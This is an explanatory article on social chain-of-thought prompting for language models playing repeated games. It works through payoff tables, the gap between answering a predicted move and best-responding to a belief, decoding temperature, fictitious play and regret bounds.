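# Social chain-of-thought prompting: asking language models to predict an opponent's move before choosing their own

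## What the prompt does and the game theory needed to describe it

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting asks a large language model to predict the other player's next move in a game, then choose its own move given that prediction. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which tested how GPT-4 and four other models play simple games against each other, scripted opponents and people. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) formalised the method as an inference step followed by an optimisation step, and studied what happens in the long run when players follow this rule. Kang's motive is economic, since AI agents have begun to search, compare and buy on people's behalf, and each agent's result in a market depends on what the other agents do.

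### One round of play

The Battle of the Sexes is a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together. One would rather watch football and the other would rather go to the ballet, but both would rather go together than alone. Akata and colleagues replaced the outings with neutral letters, J for football and F for ballet, so that the names would not sway the model. The players choose at the same time and cannot talk. Their points for one round are as follows, with player 1's first in each cell.

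| | Player 2 chooses J | Player 2 chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses J | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses F | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Suppose that in round 1 player 1 chose J, player 2 chose F, and both got nothing. At the start of round 2, the program running the experiment sends player 1's model a block of text. The first lines explain that the model is playing ten rounds with the same partner. The next four sentences describe the four cells of the table (for example, if you choose J and the other player chooses J, you win 10 points and the other player wins 7). The history follows these rules and lists both players' choices and scores for each round. Player 2's model gets the same text written from its own side. The models do not learn between rounds in any other way, so this history is the only information a model has about its partner.

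In the ordinary version of the experiment, the program asks the model only which option it chooses, and the model answers with a letter. Under SCoT, the program first asks for a prediction, which Akata and colleagues word as "Which option do you predict the other player will choose", followed by the two letters. It then copies the model's answer into a second prompt and asks for the model's own choice, so ten rounds take twenty calls to the model instead of ten. Suppose the model is player 1 and predicts F. Against F, player 1 earns seven points by choosing F and nothing by choosing J, so a model that reads the rules correctly and maximizes its points for the round should answer F, even though it would earn more if both players chose J.

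The wording of the second prompt varies between papers, which matters for interpreting their results. Akata and colleagues describe theirs as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes before it decides. Kang prints the full prompt, which tells the model that it thinks the other player will choose F in round 2. It then asks the model to imagine the outcome of J and the outcome of F, "compare which gives you a better result, and then choose", and reply with one letter. Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, use a version they call social prompting. After the rules and the history, their prompt restates the prediction and asks which option is best this round, without asking the model to imagine anything.

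Kang's second prompt gives the model a prediction and also walks it through the calculation a player should make with one. Either could explain an improvement in play. A model that already predicted its partner's move well, but didn't compare the payoffs of 7 and 0, might improve just as much from the reminder to compare them. One could separate the two effects by giving the model the reminder without a prediction, or the prediction without the reminder (which is roughly what Riemer and colleagues' wording does).

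Kang's first prompt also gives the model more information than the original did. It lists named strategies the other player might follow, with a short description of each, and in some cases includes an instruction to "strongly expect" one of them. The plain condition that Kang compares with SCoT includes the same list, so the list does not bias that comparison toward SCoT. But a SCoT player in Kang's simulations starts with hints that GPT-4 did not have in 2023.

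### Where the idea came from

The second half of the name refers to chain-of-thought prompting, which *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) defines as eliciting intermediate reasoning before a final answer. The paper credits the technique to Wei and colleagues (2022) and Kojima and colleagues (2022). Usually, a researcher adds a sentence to the end of the task, and the model writes out some reasoning followed by its answer in the same text.

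An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt can also ask about an opponent. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has the model think step by step, in a single reply, about what its opponent is likely to do and which action "best serves your long-run interest", then end with a line stating its action. SCoT splits the prediction and the choice into two replies, so the experimenter can check the prediction against the opponent's actual move. The term "chain of thought" describes SCoT a little loosely, since the only visible thought passed from the first step to the second is a J or an F. Akata and colleagues asked their models for one-token answers, and Kang asks for one letter.

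Another difference is that the single-reply prompt mentions the long run, while Kang's action question is about the best choice "in this round". SCoT in this wording invites myopic play, in which a player considers only the current round's payoff and ignores any effect on later rounds.

The social half comes from psychology. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend, and psychologists have tried to teach it. Akata and colleagues point to computer-aided training for autistic children, which normally includes questions that have the child imagine different actions and their outcomes. They cite a 2011 randomised trial by Begeer and colleagues. They also cite a 2023 paper by Moghaddam and Honey, who found that chain-of-thought prompting raises language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests.

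The researchers' more immediate reason was a puzzling result in their own data. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option in the Battle of the Sexes even against a partner who simply alternated between J and F. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict that partner's next move, it picked up the pattern. GPT-4 seemed not to use this knowledge when choosing, so they tried asking it for the prediction first. The first version of the article, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, posted in May 2023, already included the method but did not yet call it social chain-of-thought prompting.

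### Games, beliefs and best responses

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that this needs no new theory of decision. A player should pick the option with the highest expected utility, as in any other decision under uncertainty, except that here the uncertainty is about another person's action.

The table above is a payoff matrix. It has one row for each move of player 1 and one column for each move of player 2, and each cell shows the resulting points. A single round is called the stage game. When the same players play it repeatedly and remember what happened, they are playing a repeated game. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns a next move to every possible history, such as "always J" or "choose whatever my partner chose last time".

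A pure strategy in the stage game is a single move, J or F. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, such as 0.6 to J and 0.4 to F.

If you are player 1, you don't know what your partner will do, but you have a belief, which here means a probability distribution over the partner's next move. Suppose you think the partner will choose J with probability q. Choosing J earns you 10 points if the partner also chooses J and nothing otherwise, so your expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) is 10q. If you choose F, it is 7(1 − q). With q = 0.3, these are 3 and 4.9, so F is the better choice. The two are equal when 10q = 7(1 − q), which gives q = 7/17, or about 0.41. Your best response is the move with the highest expected payoff against your belief, which is J when q is above 7/17 and F when it is below. If you are certain of the partner's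 move, your best response is to choose the same move.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both players choosing J is an equilibrium here. Player 2 would rather be at the ballet, but going there alone would earn 0 points instead of 7. Both choosing F is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, the players use mixed strategies: player 1 chooses J with probability 10/17 and player 2 chooses J with probability 7/17. These probabilities leave each player indifferent between the two letters, so neither has a reason to change. The players choose the same letter a little less than half the time, and each expects about 4.1 points, which is less than either player would get in either pure equilibrium.

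A player who has worked out all three equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes still does not know which letter to choose in round 2, because that depends on which equilibrium, if any, the partner has in mind. The player needs a good prediction of the partner's move, which makes the game a natural place to try SCoT.

People who play the game repeatedly often settle on taking turns, which gives each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. Turn-taking is an equilibrium of the repeated game. As Kang points out, every move in the alternating pattern is a best response to the partner's move in that round, and a player who deviates immediately drops from 10 or 7 points to 0. Neither player has to threaten later punishment to keep the pattern going. Akata and colleagues call turn-taking "not a straightforward equilibrium", which is fair as a remark about the stage game, since a single round has no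 turns to take.

### Two games where prediction works differently

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In Akata and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points and mutual defection gives each 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is therefore the best response to either move (10 beats 8, and 5 beats 0), so in a single round, predicting the other player's move doesn't change which move is best.

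Repetition can change that, if the players do not know when the game will end. Kang works through a version with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 0 each for mutual defection. Suppose your partner cooperates until you first defect, and then defects forever. Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round. Cooperating throughout yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now yields 5, and nothing after that. Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 2/5. A myopic player correctly predicts cooperation but compares only the current round's payoffs, 5 and 3, and defects. When everyone knows that there are exactly ten rounds, as in Akata and colleagues' experiments, both players defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Constant defection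 is therefore the equilibrium play.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails; one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any pair of definite moves, the loser would want to switch, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds. A player who can predict the other's moves therefore has an advantage. The inspection game, in which, roughly, an employer can check on a worker and the worker can shirk, also has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports trials of social chain-of-thought prompting in this game with newer models than those the method was built for.

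### From probabilities to a printed letter

In a SCoT prompt, the model predicts the opponent's move by printing a letter, J or F. To produce the letter, it computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature, written T, divides the scores first, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose J has a score of 2, F has a score of 1, and no other token matters. At T = 1 the model gives J a probability of 73%. At T = 2 the probability falls to 62%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 88%. As T approaches 0, the probability of J approaches 1, and software treats a setting of exactly 0 as an instruction to take the top token, which is called deterministic decoding. Stochastic decoding draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so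 it can produce an F from the same model, history and question. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all their models and took whichever of J and F had the higher probability. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses the scores instead, applying a softmax to those for Cooperate and Defect alone. At temperature 0, a model that gives J a probability of 51% prints the same letter as one that gives it 99%, so the letter alone does not show how strongly the model favors J.

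## Predicting one move and answering it, compared with best response to a belief

In the Battle of the Sexes, J is player 1's better choice when the partner's probability of choosing J is above 7/17, or about 41%. A SCoT player has no way to apply that threshold because it responds to a single predicted move. Suppose the partner will choose J with probability 0.45, and the model's internal probabilities match this. The more likely move is F, and the best response to F is F, which earns 3.85 points on average, while J would earn 4.5. The model loses 0.65 points on average, despite having an accurate belief and comparing payoffs correctly, because its prediction leaves out the 45% chance of J.

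### The prompt as an operator

Kang defines SCoT as a rule that takes a history and returns a move. Write h for the history so far and q(a′ | h) for the probability that the player's belief gives to the opponent's move a′. The rule first selects the opponent's likeliest move:

â = the move a′ that maximises q(a′ | h)

It then selects the player's best response to that move alone:

b(â) = the move a that maximises u(a, â)

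Here u(a, a′) is the player's payoff this round from playing a against a′. The predict-then-act operator is the whole chain from h to q to â to b(â). A fixed rule breaks any ties in choosing â or b(â), so the same history always leads to the same move.

The textbook rule starts from the same belief and the same payoffs, but it keeps the whole of q:

a* = the move a that maximises the sum, over every a′, of q(a′ | h) × u(a, a′)

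A player who best-responds to a belief weights each possible opponent move by its probability and chooses the move with the highest average payoff. The SCoT player considers only the opponent move it predicts, and chooses the move with the highest payoff against it.

Kang says that answering a point prediction is not, in general, the same as best responding to a mixed belief. The paper's appendix labels the prompts less carefully, calling the first "belief elicitation" and the second a best response to the elicited belief, although the model reports a move rather than a belief. It describes the first step more loosely than the formal definition does, as filling in the opponent's missing move by asking the model. That could mean a random draw from q as well as the likeliest move. The appendix also allows the second step to count payoffs in later rounds, whereas the formal definition counts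 only those in the current round.

The operator is an idealisation of the prompt. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* describes the method without mentioning maximising. Applying Kang's definition to the method requires assuming that the model has a belief q, that the printed letter is the most likely move under q, and that the second answer is a best response to that letter.

### A stag hunt

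In the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately whether to go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Your points are as follows.

| | Partner hunts Stag | Partner hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt Stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt Hare | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a player believes the opponent will choose Stag with probability q(Stag) = 0.6. Hunting the stag earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 points on average and hunting the hare earns 3, so the best response to the belief is Hare. But the opponent's most likely move is Stag, and the best response to Stag is Stag. A SCoT player with this belief therefore chooses Stag and earns an average of 0.6 points less per round than Hare would earn.

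The reason is that one mistake loses more points than the other. If your partner hunts the stag, you gain 1 point by joining in (4 instead of 3). If your partner goes for the hare, you lose 3 points by hunting the stag alone. If q is the probability that your partner hunts the stag, the two options break even when q × 1 = (1 − q) × 3, which gives q = 0.75. A SCoT player instead switches at q = 0.5, in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad. It does so in every game with two moves on each side and no dominant option, whatever the payoffs. In the stag hunt, it makes the wrong choice for any q between 0.5 and 0.75. The expected loss is 3 − 4q points, which falls from nearly 1 just above q = 0.5 to 0 at q = 0.75.

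In some games, a player loses the same amount from either mistake. One of Kang's games is a Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work or shirk. A recipient who gets help scores 0 by shirking and −1 by working. Without help, shirking scores −3 and working −2. Either mistake loses the recipient 1 point, so the break-even belief is exactly 0.5, and the recipient loses nothing in the current round by answering the most likely move. The same is true in matching pennies. In the Battle of the Sexes, the losses are 10 and 7 points, so answering the most likely move leads player 1 to pick the worse move only when q(J) is between 0.41 and 0.5. Experiments in games like these are a weak test of how much players lose by relying on point predictions.

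The loss can be much larger with more than one opponent. Under Kang's definition, the player predicts the joint move of all its opponents, one move for each. Suppose a stag hunt has ten partners, all of whom must join in for the hunt to succeed, and each independently hunts the stag with probability 0.6. The most likely joint move is that all ten hunt the stag, since any other particular combination is less probable. A SCoT player therefore hunts the stag too. But the probability that all ten do so is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the player earns about 0.02 points on average when it could have had 3.

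### A hedge that no prediction leads to

In the stag hunt, the SCoT player chooses Hare for some beliefs, but in some other games it never chooses a particular good move, whatever it believes. Suppose the opponent chooses between L and R, and you have three options.

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| You play T | 10 | 0 |
| You play M | 7 | 7 |
| You play B | 0 | 10 |

T earns 10 if the opponent plays L and 0 otherwise, B earns 10 if the opponent plays R and 0 otherwise, and M earns 7 either way. If the player believes the opponent will play L with probability q(L), the expected payoff is 10q(L) for T and 10(1 − q(L)) for B. M is therefore optimal when q(L) is between 0.3 and 0.7. At q(L) = 0.5, M earns 7, while T and B each earn 5 on average.

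A SCoT player never chooses M, because M yields 7 against either predicted move, while T yields 10 against L and B yields 10 against R. Better forecasting doesn't help, since even a player with exactly the right belief must predict either L or R. Drawing the prediction at random from q doesn't help either, because each draw is still a single move.

Game theorists have long distinguished point forecasts, which put all the probability on one move, from assessments that spread it over several. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, started from the view that a rational player optimises against some probabilistic assessment of what the others will do, provided the assessment fits everything the player knows. Bernheim used point forecasts in a worked example because they are easy to follow, but called them unrealistic and added that players generally justify their strategies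 with spread assessments. Only a spread assessment can justify M, but a point forecast is enough for other moves. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, if both players predict J, both choose J, and each has answered correctly without needing the rest of the distribution.

Hedging of this kind takes at least three options. If you have only two, an option that is worse against both L and R is also worse against every mixture of them, so you would never want it. Four of the five games in Kang's simulations give each player two options, so a SCoT player in those games has no hedge to miss, though it can still switch options at the wrong belief.

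A further complication in rock-paper-scissors, one of the games in *Position*, is that the most likely of the three moves can have well under half the probability. Suppose you think your opponent will play rock with probability 40%, scissors 38% and paper 22%, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Paper, the answer to rock, wins 40% of the time and loses 38% of the time, so it scores only 0.02 on average. Rock scores 0.16, since it beats scissors 38% of the time and loses to paper 22% of the time.

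### When the two rules agree

If the player is certain of the opponent's move, the two rules are the same calculation, because the belief puts all its probability on that move. They also lead to the same choice when the player has a dominant action, one that is strictly better than the alternatives against every move, such as defection in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two rules also agree under a weaker condition, when one action is the single best response to every move the player thinks possible, even if it does badly against moves the player has ruled out. For example, the hedging game could have an extra column, C, where the payoff is 8 for T, 7 for M and 0 for B. A player who is sure that the opponent won't choose R should choose T however it divides its belief between L and C, because T is the best response to both. The SCoT player will predict either L or C, so it also chooses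 T.

When payoffs tie, a SCoT player can choose a move that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose X yields 5 against both L and R, while Y yields 5 against L and 0 against R. If the player predicts L, both moves yield 5, and its tie-breaking rule might select Y. A player who best-responds to a belief chooses X whenever that belief gives R any probability above zero.

The rules can also agree outside these cases. In the stag hunt, they agree for every belief below 0.5 or above 0.75.

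### Where the lost points go

So far the player has had the right belief and has answered its prediction correctly. A real model can fail at either task, and each failure costs points in a different way from the point prediction itself. Let p be the true probability distribution of the opponent's next move, and compare the average payoffs, under p, of four moves: the best response to p, the best response to the player's belief q, the best response to the predicted move â, and the move the model actually makes. The drop from each move to the next gives one source of loss:

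- a wrong belief (the player responds well to q, but q differs from p)
- the reduction of the belief to one move
- a failure to maximise in the second step

The three add up to the player's total loss for the round, which is its regret.

If the true probability of L in the hedging game is 0.6, M earns 7 on average, T earns 6 and B earns 4. Two models might both predict L but choose B, with one believing that L has probability 0.65 and the other 0.8.

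| | Model that believes 0.65 | Model that believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the truth | M, 7 | M, 7 |
| Best response to the belief | M, 7 | T, 6 |
| Best response to the predicted move | T, 6 | T, 6 |
| Move actually made | B, 4 | B, 4 |
| Loss from a wrong belief | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from reducing the belief to one move | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from failing to maximise | 2 | 2 |

Both models lose 3 points and print the same two letters. From the letters alone, an experimenter can see that B is a bad answer to L. To find out whether the other point was lost because the belief was wrong or because it was reduced to one predicted move, the experimenter would also need the probabilities behind the prediction, and would have to accept them as the model's belief.

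The losses can also cancel. A wrong belief never helps on average, because no move does better than the best response to a correct belief, but the other two terms can be negative. In the stag hunt with a correct belief of 0.6, a model that predicts Stag and then hunts the hare has answered its own prediction badly but made the best choice available. It earns 0.6 points more than a model that follows the operator exactly. So when a model's moves don't match its predictions, the cause could be a failure to use the prediction or caution about an uncertain one. In a game such as the Battle of the Sexes with a partner who strictly alternates, there is little uncertainty, so mismatches are more likely to be failures to use the prediction, of the kind *Position* measured.

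### How much a wrong belief can cost

Kang proves a bound on the loss from a wrong belief in terms of total variation distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of moves. When the opponent has two moves, this is the difference in the probability of either one, so beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7 in Stag are 0.1 apart.

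Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the player best responds to q when the truth p is at distance d from q. The player then loses at most 2d compared with the best response to p. Because payoffs are limited to this range, replacing q with p changes the expected payoff of any action by at most d. In the worst case, the expected payoff of the chosen action falls by d and that of another action rises by d, which opens a gap of 2d. If the player's action was already ξ worse than the best response to q, the bound becomes ξ + 2d.

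Matching pennies shows that the bound can't be improved. Suppose you win by matching the other player's coin, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. You think heads and tails are equally likely, so both choices look equally good, and you show heads. The other player shows heads 40% of the time, so you win with probability 0.4, but you could have won with probability 0.6 by showing tails. The distance between your belief and the true probabilities is 0.1, and your expected payoff is 0.2 lower than it could have been.

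The loss is usually smaller than the bound. In the stag hunt, a player who believes the opponent will hunt the stag with probability 0.8 also hunts the stag. If the true probability is 0.7, the player earns 2.8 points on average, 0.2 less than the 3 points from choosing Hare. The bound is 0.8 points, after multiplying by 4 because payoffs in this game run from 0 to 4.

The bound applies to a player who best responds to a belief. Small errors in belief do this player little harm, because when a slight change in belief changes the best response, the old and new actions must be nearly equal in value. This player switches between Hare and Stag at q = 0.75, where both earn 3. The SCoT player switches at 0.5, where Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 3. If its belief rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it moves from Hare to Stag and gives up 0.96 points, even if 0.51 is exactly right.

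The bound still applies to a SCoT player if we treat its prediction as a belief that gives probability 1 to â. The distance from this belief to the truth is 1 − p(â), the probability that the prediction is wrong, so the loss is at most twice that. A direct argument halves this bound. If the prediction is right, no other action would have earned more, and if it is wrong, another action could have earned at most 1 more, so the average loss is at most 1 − p(â).

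If the opponent makes the predicted move 90% of the time, a SCoT player that maximises correctly loses at most 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. This limit includes losses both from a wrong belief and from reducing the belief to a single move. It explains why the method suits predictable partners, such as one who alternates between J and F. At 60%, as in the two-player stag hunt, the limit is 0.4, or 1.6 points, while the actual loss is 0.6 points. With ten partners, the prediction is wrong more than 99% of the time, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

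### Certainty equivalence

Economists have studied a related shortcut since the 1950s. A government planning its spending over several years doesn't know future prices or harvests. In principle, it should find the strategy that does best on average across all possible outcomes, which is hard. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the planner can replace each uncertain quantity with its mean, solve that simpler problem, and still get the right action for the first period. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil describes this as splitting the decision into two steps and credits the original theorem to Herbert Simon.

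Like SCoT, this procedure separates forecasting from optimising and replaces a distribution with a single value. *Certainty equivalence and model uncertainty* gives the standard conditions under which this works, which are that the objective is quadratic and the state of the system follows a linear law from one period to the next. For a one-period example, suppose you choose a number a, x is random with mean μ and variance σ², and your payoff is −(a − x)². Your expected payoff is then −(a − μ)² − σ². Your choice doesn't affect σ², so you can ignore the uncertainty and set a = μ.

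A payoff table for a game generally has no such structure, and SCoT also uses the most likely value where Theil uses the mean. This difference matters even when the payoff is quadratic. If x is 0 with probability 0.51 and 10 with probability 0.49, the mean is 4.9, and choosing it gives an expected payoff of about −25. Choosing 0, the most likely value, gives −49. Choosing the mean is a hedge, like M, even though x is never 4.9. The mean can't be used in the Battle of the Sexes, because the moves J and F have no average.

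### Fictitious play

George Brown described fictitious play, a procedure for repeated games, in a 1949 RAND report and a 1951 book chapter. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) summarises it as choosing "the best pure strategy against the accumulated mixed strategy" of the opponent, and proves that it finds the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game. The player's belief is a tally of the opponent's past moves. If your partner has hunted the stag in six of the ten rounds so far, you believe that Stag has probability 0.6.

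With this belief, a player using fictitious play hunts the hare, while a SCoT player that also kept a tally would hunt the stag. Neither player randomises, so one can't tell the methods apart that way. Their moves differ because fictitious play responds to the whole tally rather than to one predicted move.

The tally is also a restrictive way to form a belief. Against a partner who alternates between J and F, it settles near 50% and never reflects the pattern. Kang's operator doesn't specify how q is formed, so a SCoT player may notice that J always follows F and predict the next move with confidence. Whether it does depends on the model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* fitted several learning rules to language models' choices in the inspection game, including fictitious play and a simpler rule that learns from payoffs without representing the opponent. With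 SCoT, the best-fitting rule shifted towards closer tracking of the opponent. For Gemini under ordinary prompting, no learning rule predicted the choices better than a fixed mixed equilibrium. Under SCoT, influence play was clearly the best fit. It extends fictitious play by having the player also account for how its own moves affect the opponent.

Two SCoT players can fail to coordinate because they answer the same history at the same time. The modern form of fictitious play has the same weakness. In Brown's original version, the players updated in turn, so one of them responded to a tally that already included the other's newest move, but later authors mostly had both players update at once (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*). Berger gives the example of a coordination game with two moves in which the players start out mismatched. Each switches to match the other's last move,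 and they are mismatched again. The same happens to SCoT players in the Battle of the Sexes if player 1 opens with J, player 2 opens with F, and each predicts that the other will repeat its move. They play F and J in round 2 and again score nothing.

### Levels of reasoning

A better prediction would take into account that the partner is predicting too. Level-k theories describe players by how many steps of this reasoning they carry out. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is 2/3, a level-0 player either picks at random, which gives 50 on average, or picks 50 because it stands out. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22. Repeating this reasoning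 indefinitely leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. In the first round of the sessions with fractions of 1/2 and 2/3, almost half of the choices were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

SCoT adds one step of reasoning to those used to make the prediction. If the model predicts that its partner will repeat its last move, SCoT gives the best reply to the last round, which Nagel compares to Cournot's model of competing firms. If the model bases its prediction on what its partner expects it to do, the final move is a level higher. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) builds the levels explicitly. The model predicts an action in one context, and the program passes that action to a fresh context, where the model looks for the best response to an opponent who has anticipated it. Against such an opponent, a model that stopped at level 1 did well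 only in games where the best move was the same as against a level-0 opponent.

That chain, like SCoT, passes a single action from each stage to the next, but level-k reasoning can also use the probabilities of different actions. Suppose a level-0 partner in the stag hunt picks Stag or Hare at random with equal odds. A level-1 player who best responds to those odds chooses Hare, because its expected payoff is 3 and Stag's is 2. A SCoT player has no most likely move to predict, so it falls back on its tie-breaking rule.

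In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong let players be unsure of each other's level. Each player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels and best responds to that mixture. Suppose a level-2 player in the guessing game thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1. The player expects an average of about 42 and picks two-thirds of that, which is 28. A player who was sure that everyone else was at level 1 would pick 22. The paper finds that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games.

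## How deterministic and stochastic decoding change the prediction

A SCoT player who thinks its partner will hunt the stag with probability 0.6 predicts Stag in every round if the program always takes the model's most probable answer. If the program draws the answer at random from the model's probabilities, the same player predicts Stag in about six rounds out of ten and Hare in the rest. The model, the belief and the prompts haven't changed, but the player now follows a different strategy. The decoding setting is therefore part of the decision rule, and a result about one setting need not hold for another. (The calculations below take the model's probabilities for its possible answers to be its belief q, which is itself open to doubt.)

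### Temperature as a power of the belief

Dividing a token's score z by T turns exp(z) into exp(z) raised to the power 1/T. If the probabilities at T = 1 are q, the chance of predicting a move a′ at temperature T is therefore proportional to

q(a′)^(1/T)

For a belief of 0.6 in Stag and 0.4 in Hare, T = 0.5 squares both numbers, giving 0.36 and 0.16. The chance of predicting Stag is then 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. At T = 2, the formula takes square roots, and the chance falls to 0.55. The prediction is a draw from the belief itself only at T = 1. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that developers typically adjust the temperature when a model produces text, not during training. An experimenter can therefore change the predictions without changing what the model has learned.

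### One draw against the likeliest move

If a player believes its opponent will choose Stag with probability 0.6 and responds to the likeliest move, it always hunts the stag and loses 0.6 points a round. A player with the same belief who responds to a single random draw hunts the stag only when the draw is Stag, so it loses 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 points a round on average. The second player loses less even though its predictions are less accurate. If the belief is right, a random draw is correct 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the likeliest move.

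Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and you win 1 point for each correct guess, so your average score equals your accuracy. Always guessing heads earns 0.60 points per flip on average, while randomly guessing heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, which psychologists call probability matching, earns 0.52.

| Temperature of the prediction | Chance of predicting the likelier outcome | Average loss in the stag hunt | Average earnings from the coin |
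|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The loss in the stag hunt keeps falling towards 0.30 as the temperature rises. At that limit, the player picks either move with equal probability, whatever it expects its partner to do, so the improvement doesn't come from using the belief better.

When each player has two moves and neither of yours is dominant, if responding to the opponent's most likely move already gives you the better action, drawing the prediction at random can only hurt. If it gives you the worse action, a random draw helps because it sometimes picks the less likely move, which leads to the better action. In the stag hunt, a draw helps when the belief in Stag is between 0.5 and 0.75. Outside that range, it can do much worse. At a belief of 0.3, a player who draws hunts the stag 30% of the time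 and gives up an average of 1.8 points each time, for an average loss of 0.54 points a round, while a player who responds to the most likely move correctly hunts the hare. If all beliefs from 0 to 1 were equally common, responding to the most likely move would lose an average of 0.125 points a round, and responding to a single draw would lose 0.29.

Drawing the prediction at random has a much bigger advantage in the stag hunt with ten partners, where a player who responds to the most likely joint move loses nearly 3 points every round. A random draw of all ten moves almost always includes at least one hare, so a player who responds to the draw hunts the stag only 0.6% of the time and loses about 0.02 points on average.

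The comparison matters for someone who runs a model and sees only the letter it prints. A player who knows q could work out the best response directly and lose nothing, so a single draw is not a good rule for that player.

### Combining several draws

An experimenter who sees only letters can ask for the prediction several times, but how they combine the answers then matters more than how many there are. Suppose the program draws three predictions in the stag hunt and uses the share of Stags as its belief. The player hunts the stag only if this share is above 0.75, so all three draws must be Stag. That happens with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and the average loss is about 0.13 points. If the program instead responds only to the most common answer, the player hunts the stag whenever at least two draws are Stag. That happens with probability 0.648, and the average loss is about 0.39 points, slightly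 worse than with a single draw.

With 25 draws, averaging loses about 0.04 points and the majority vote loses about 0.51. More draws bring the average closer to the true belief, and so to the best response, but they bring the vote closer to the most likely move, which is the wrong move to respond to here. The loss from averaging does not fall steadily as draws are added. It is 0.20 with five draws, more than with three, because four predictions of Stag out of five are enough to make the player hunt the stag.

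Averaging also lets the player hedge. In the hedging game, M earns 7 points against either move, but a player acting on a single prediction or a majority vote never chooses it. If L and R are equally likely and the program averages three draws, the draws are mixed three times out of four. The estimated belief is then 1/3 or 2/3, and the player chooses M. Across all cases, averaging raises the player's average score from 5 points to 6.5.

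To get this benefit, the program has to give the model the shares, for instance by stating that the predicted probability of Stag is 2/3. This changes the second SCoT prompt, which originally names one move.

### How much a single draw can lose

Kang bases most of the paper's theory on posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR). The player assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about the opponent's whole strategy and updates these probabilities after every round. Before each move, it draws one hypothesis according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang prefers PS-BR to exact best response for modeling language models because their answers normally come from stochastic decoding.

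In the myopic version, the player counts only the current round's payoff. Let p(g) be the probability of hypothesis g, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Kang's Lemma 5.6 states that, judged by the player's own belief, myopic PS-BR loses at most

1 − the sum of p(g)² over all hypotheses

compared with the best response to that belief. This is the probability that two independent draws from the belief disagree.

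To prove the bound above, let M(g) be the most the player can earn if hypothesis g is true. The player believes g with probability p(g) and independently draws it with the same probability. So with probability p(g)², g is both drawn and true, and the player earns M(g). When the draw is wrong, the player earns at least 0, so its average is at least the sum of p(g)²M(g). No action can average more than the sum of p(g)M(g), because no action earns more than M(g) when g is true. The gap between the two sums is largest when every M(g) equals 1, where it equals the bound.

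If the two hypotheses in the stag hunt are "always Stag" with probability 0.6 and "always Hare" with probability 0.4, the bound is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, or 1.92 points on the game's scale of 0 to 4. The actual loss is only 0.36 points, but a much tighter bound would fail in other games, where the loss comes close to the bound. In the hedging game, if the payoff of M is raised from 7 to 9.9 and L and R are equally likely, acting on a single draw earns 5 on average and M earns 9.9. The loss is then 4.9 points, and the bound is 5.

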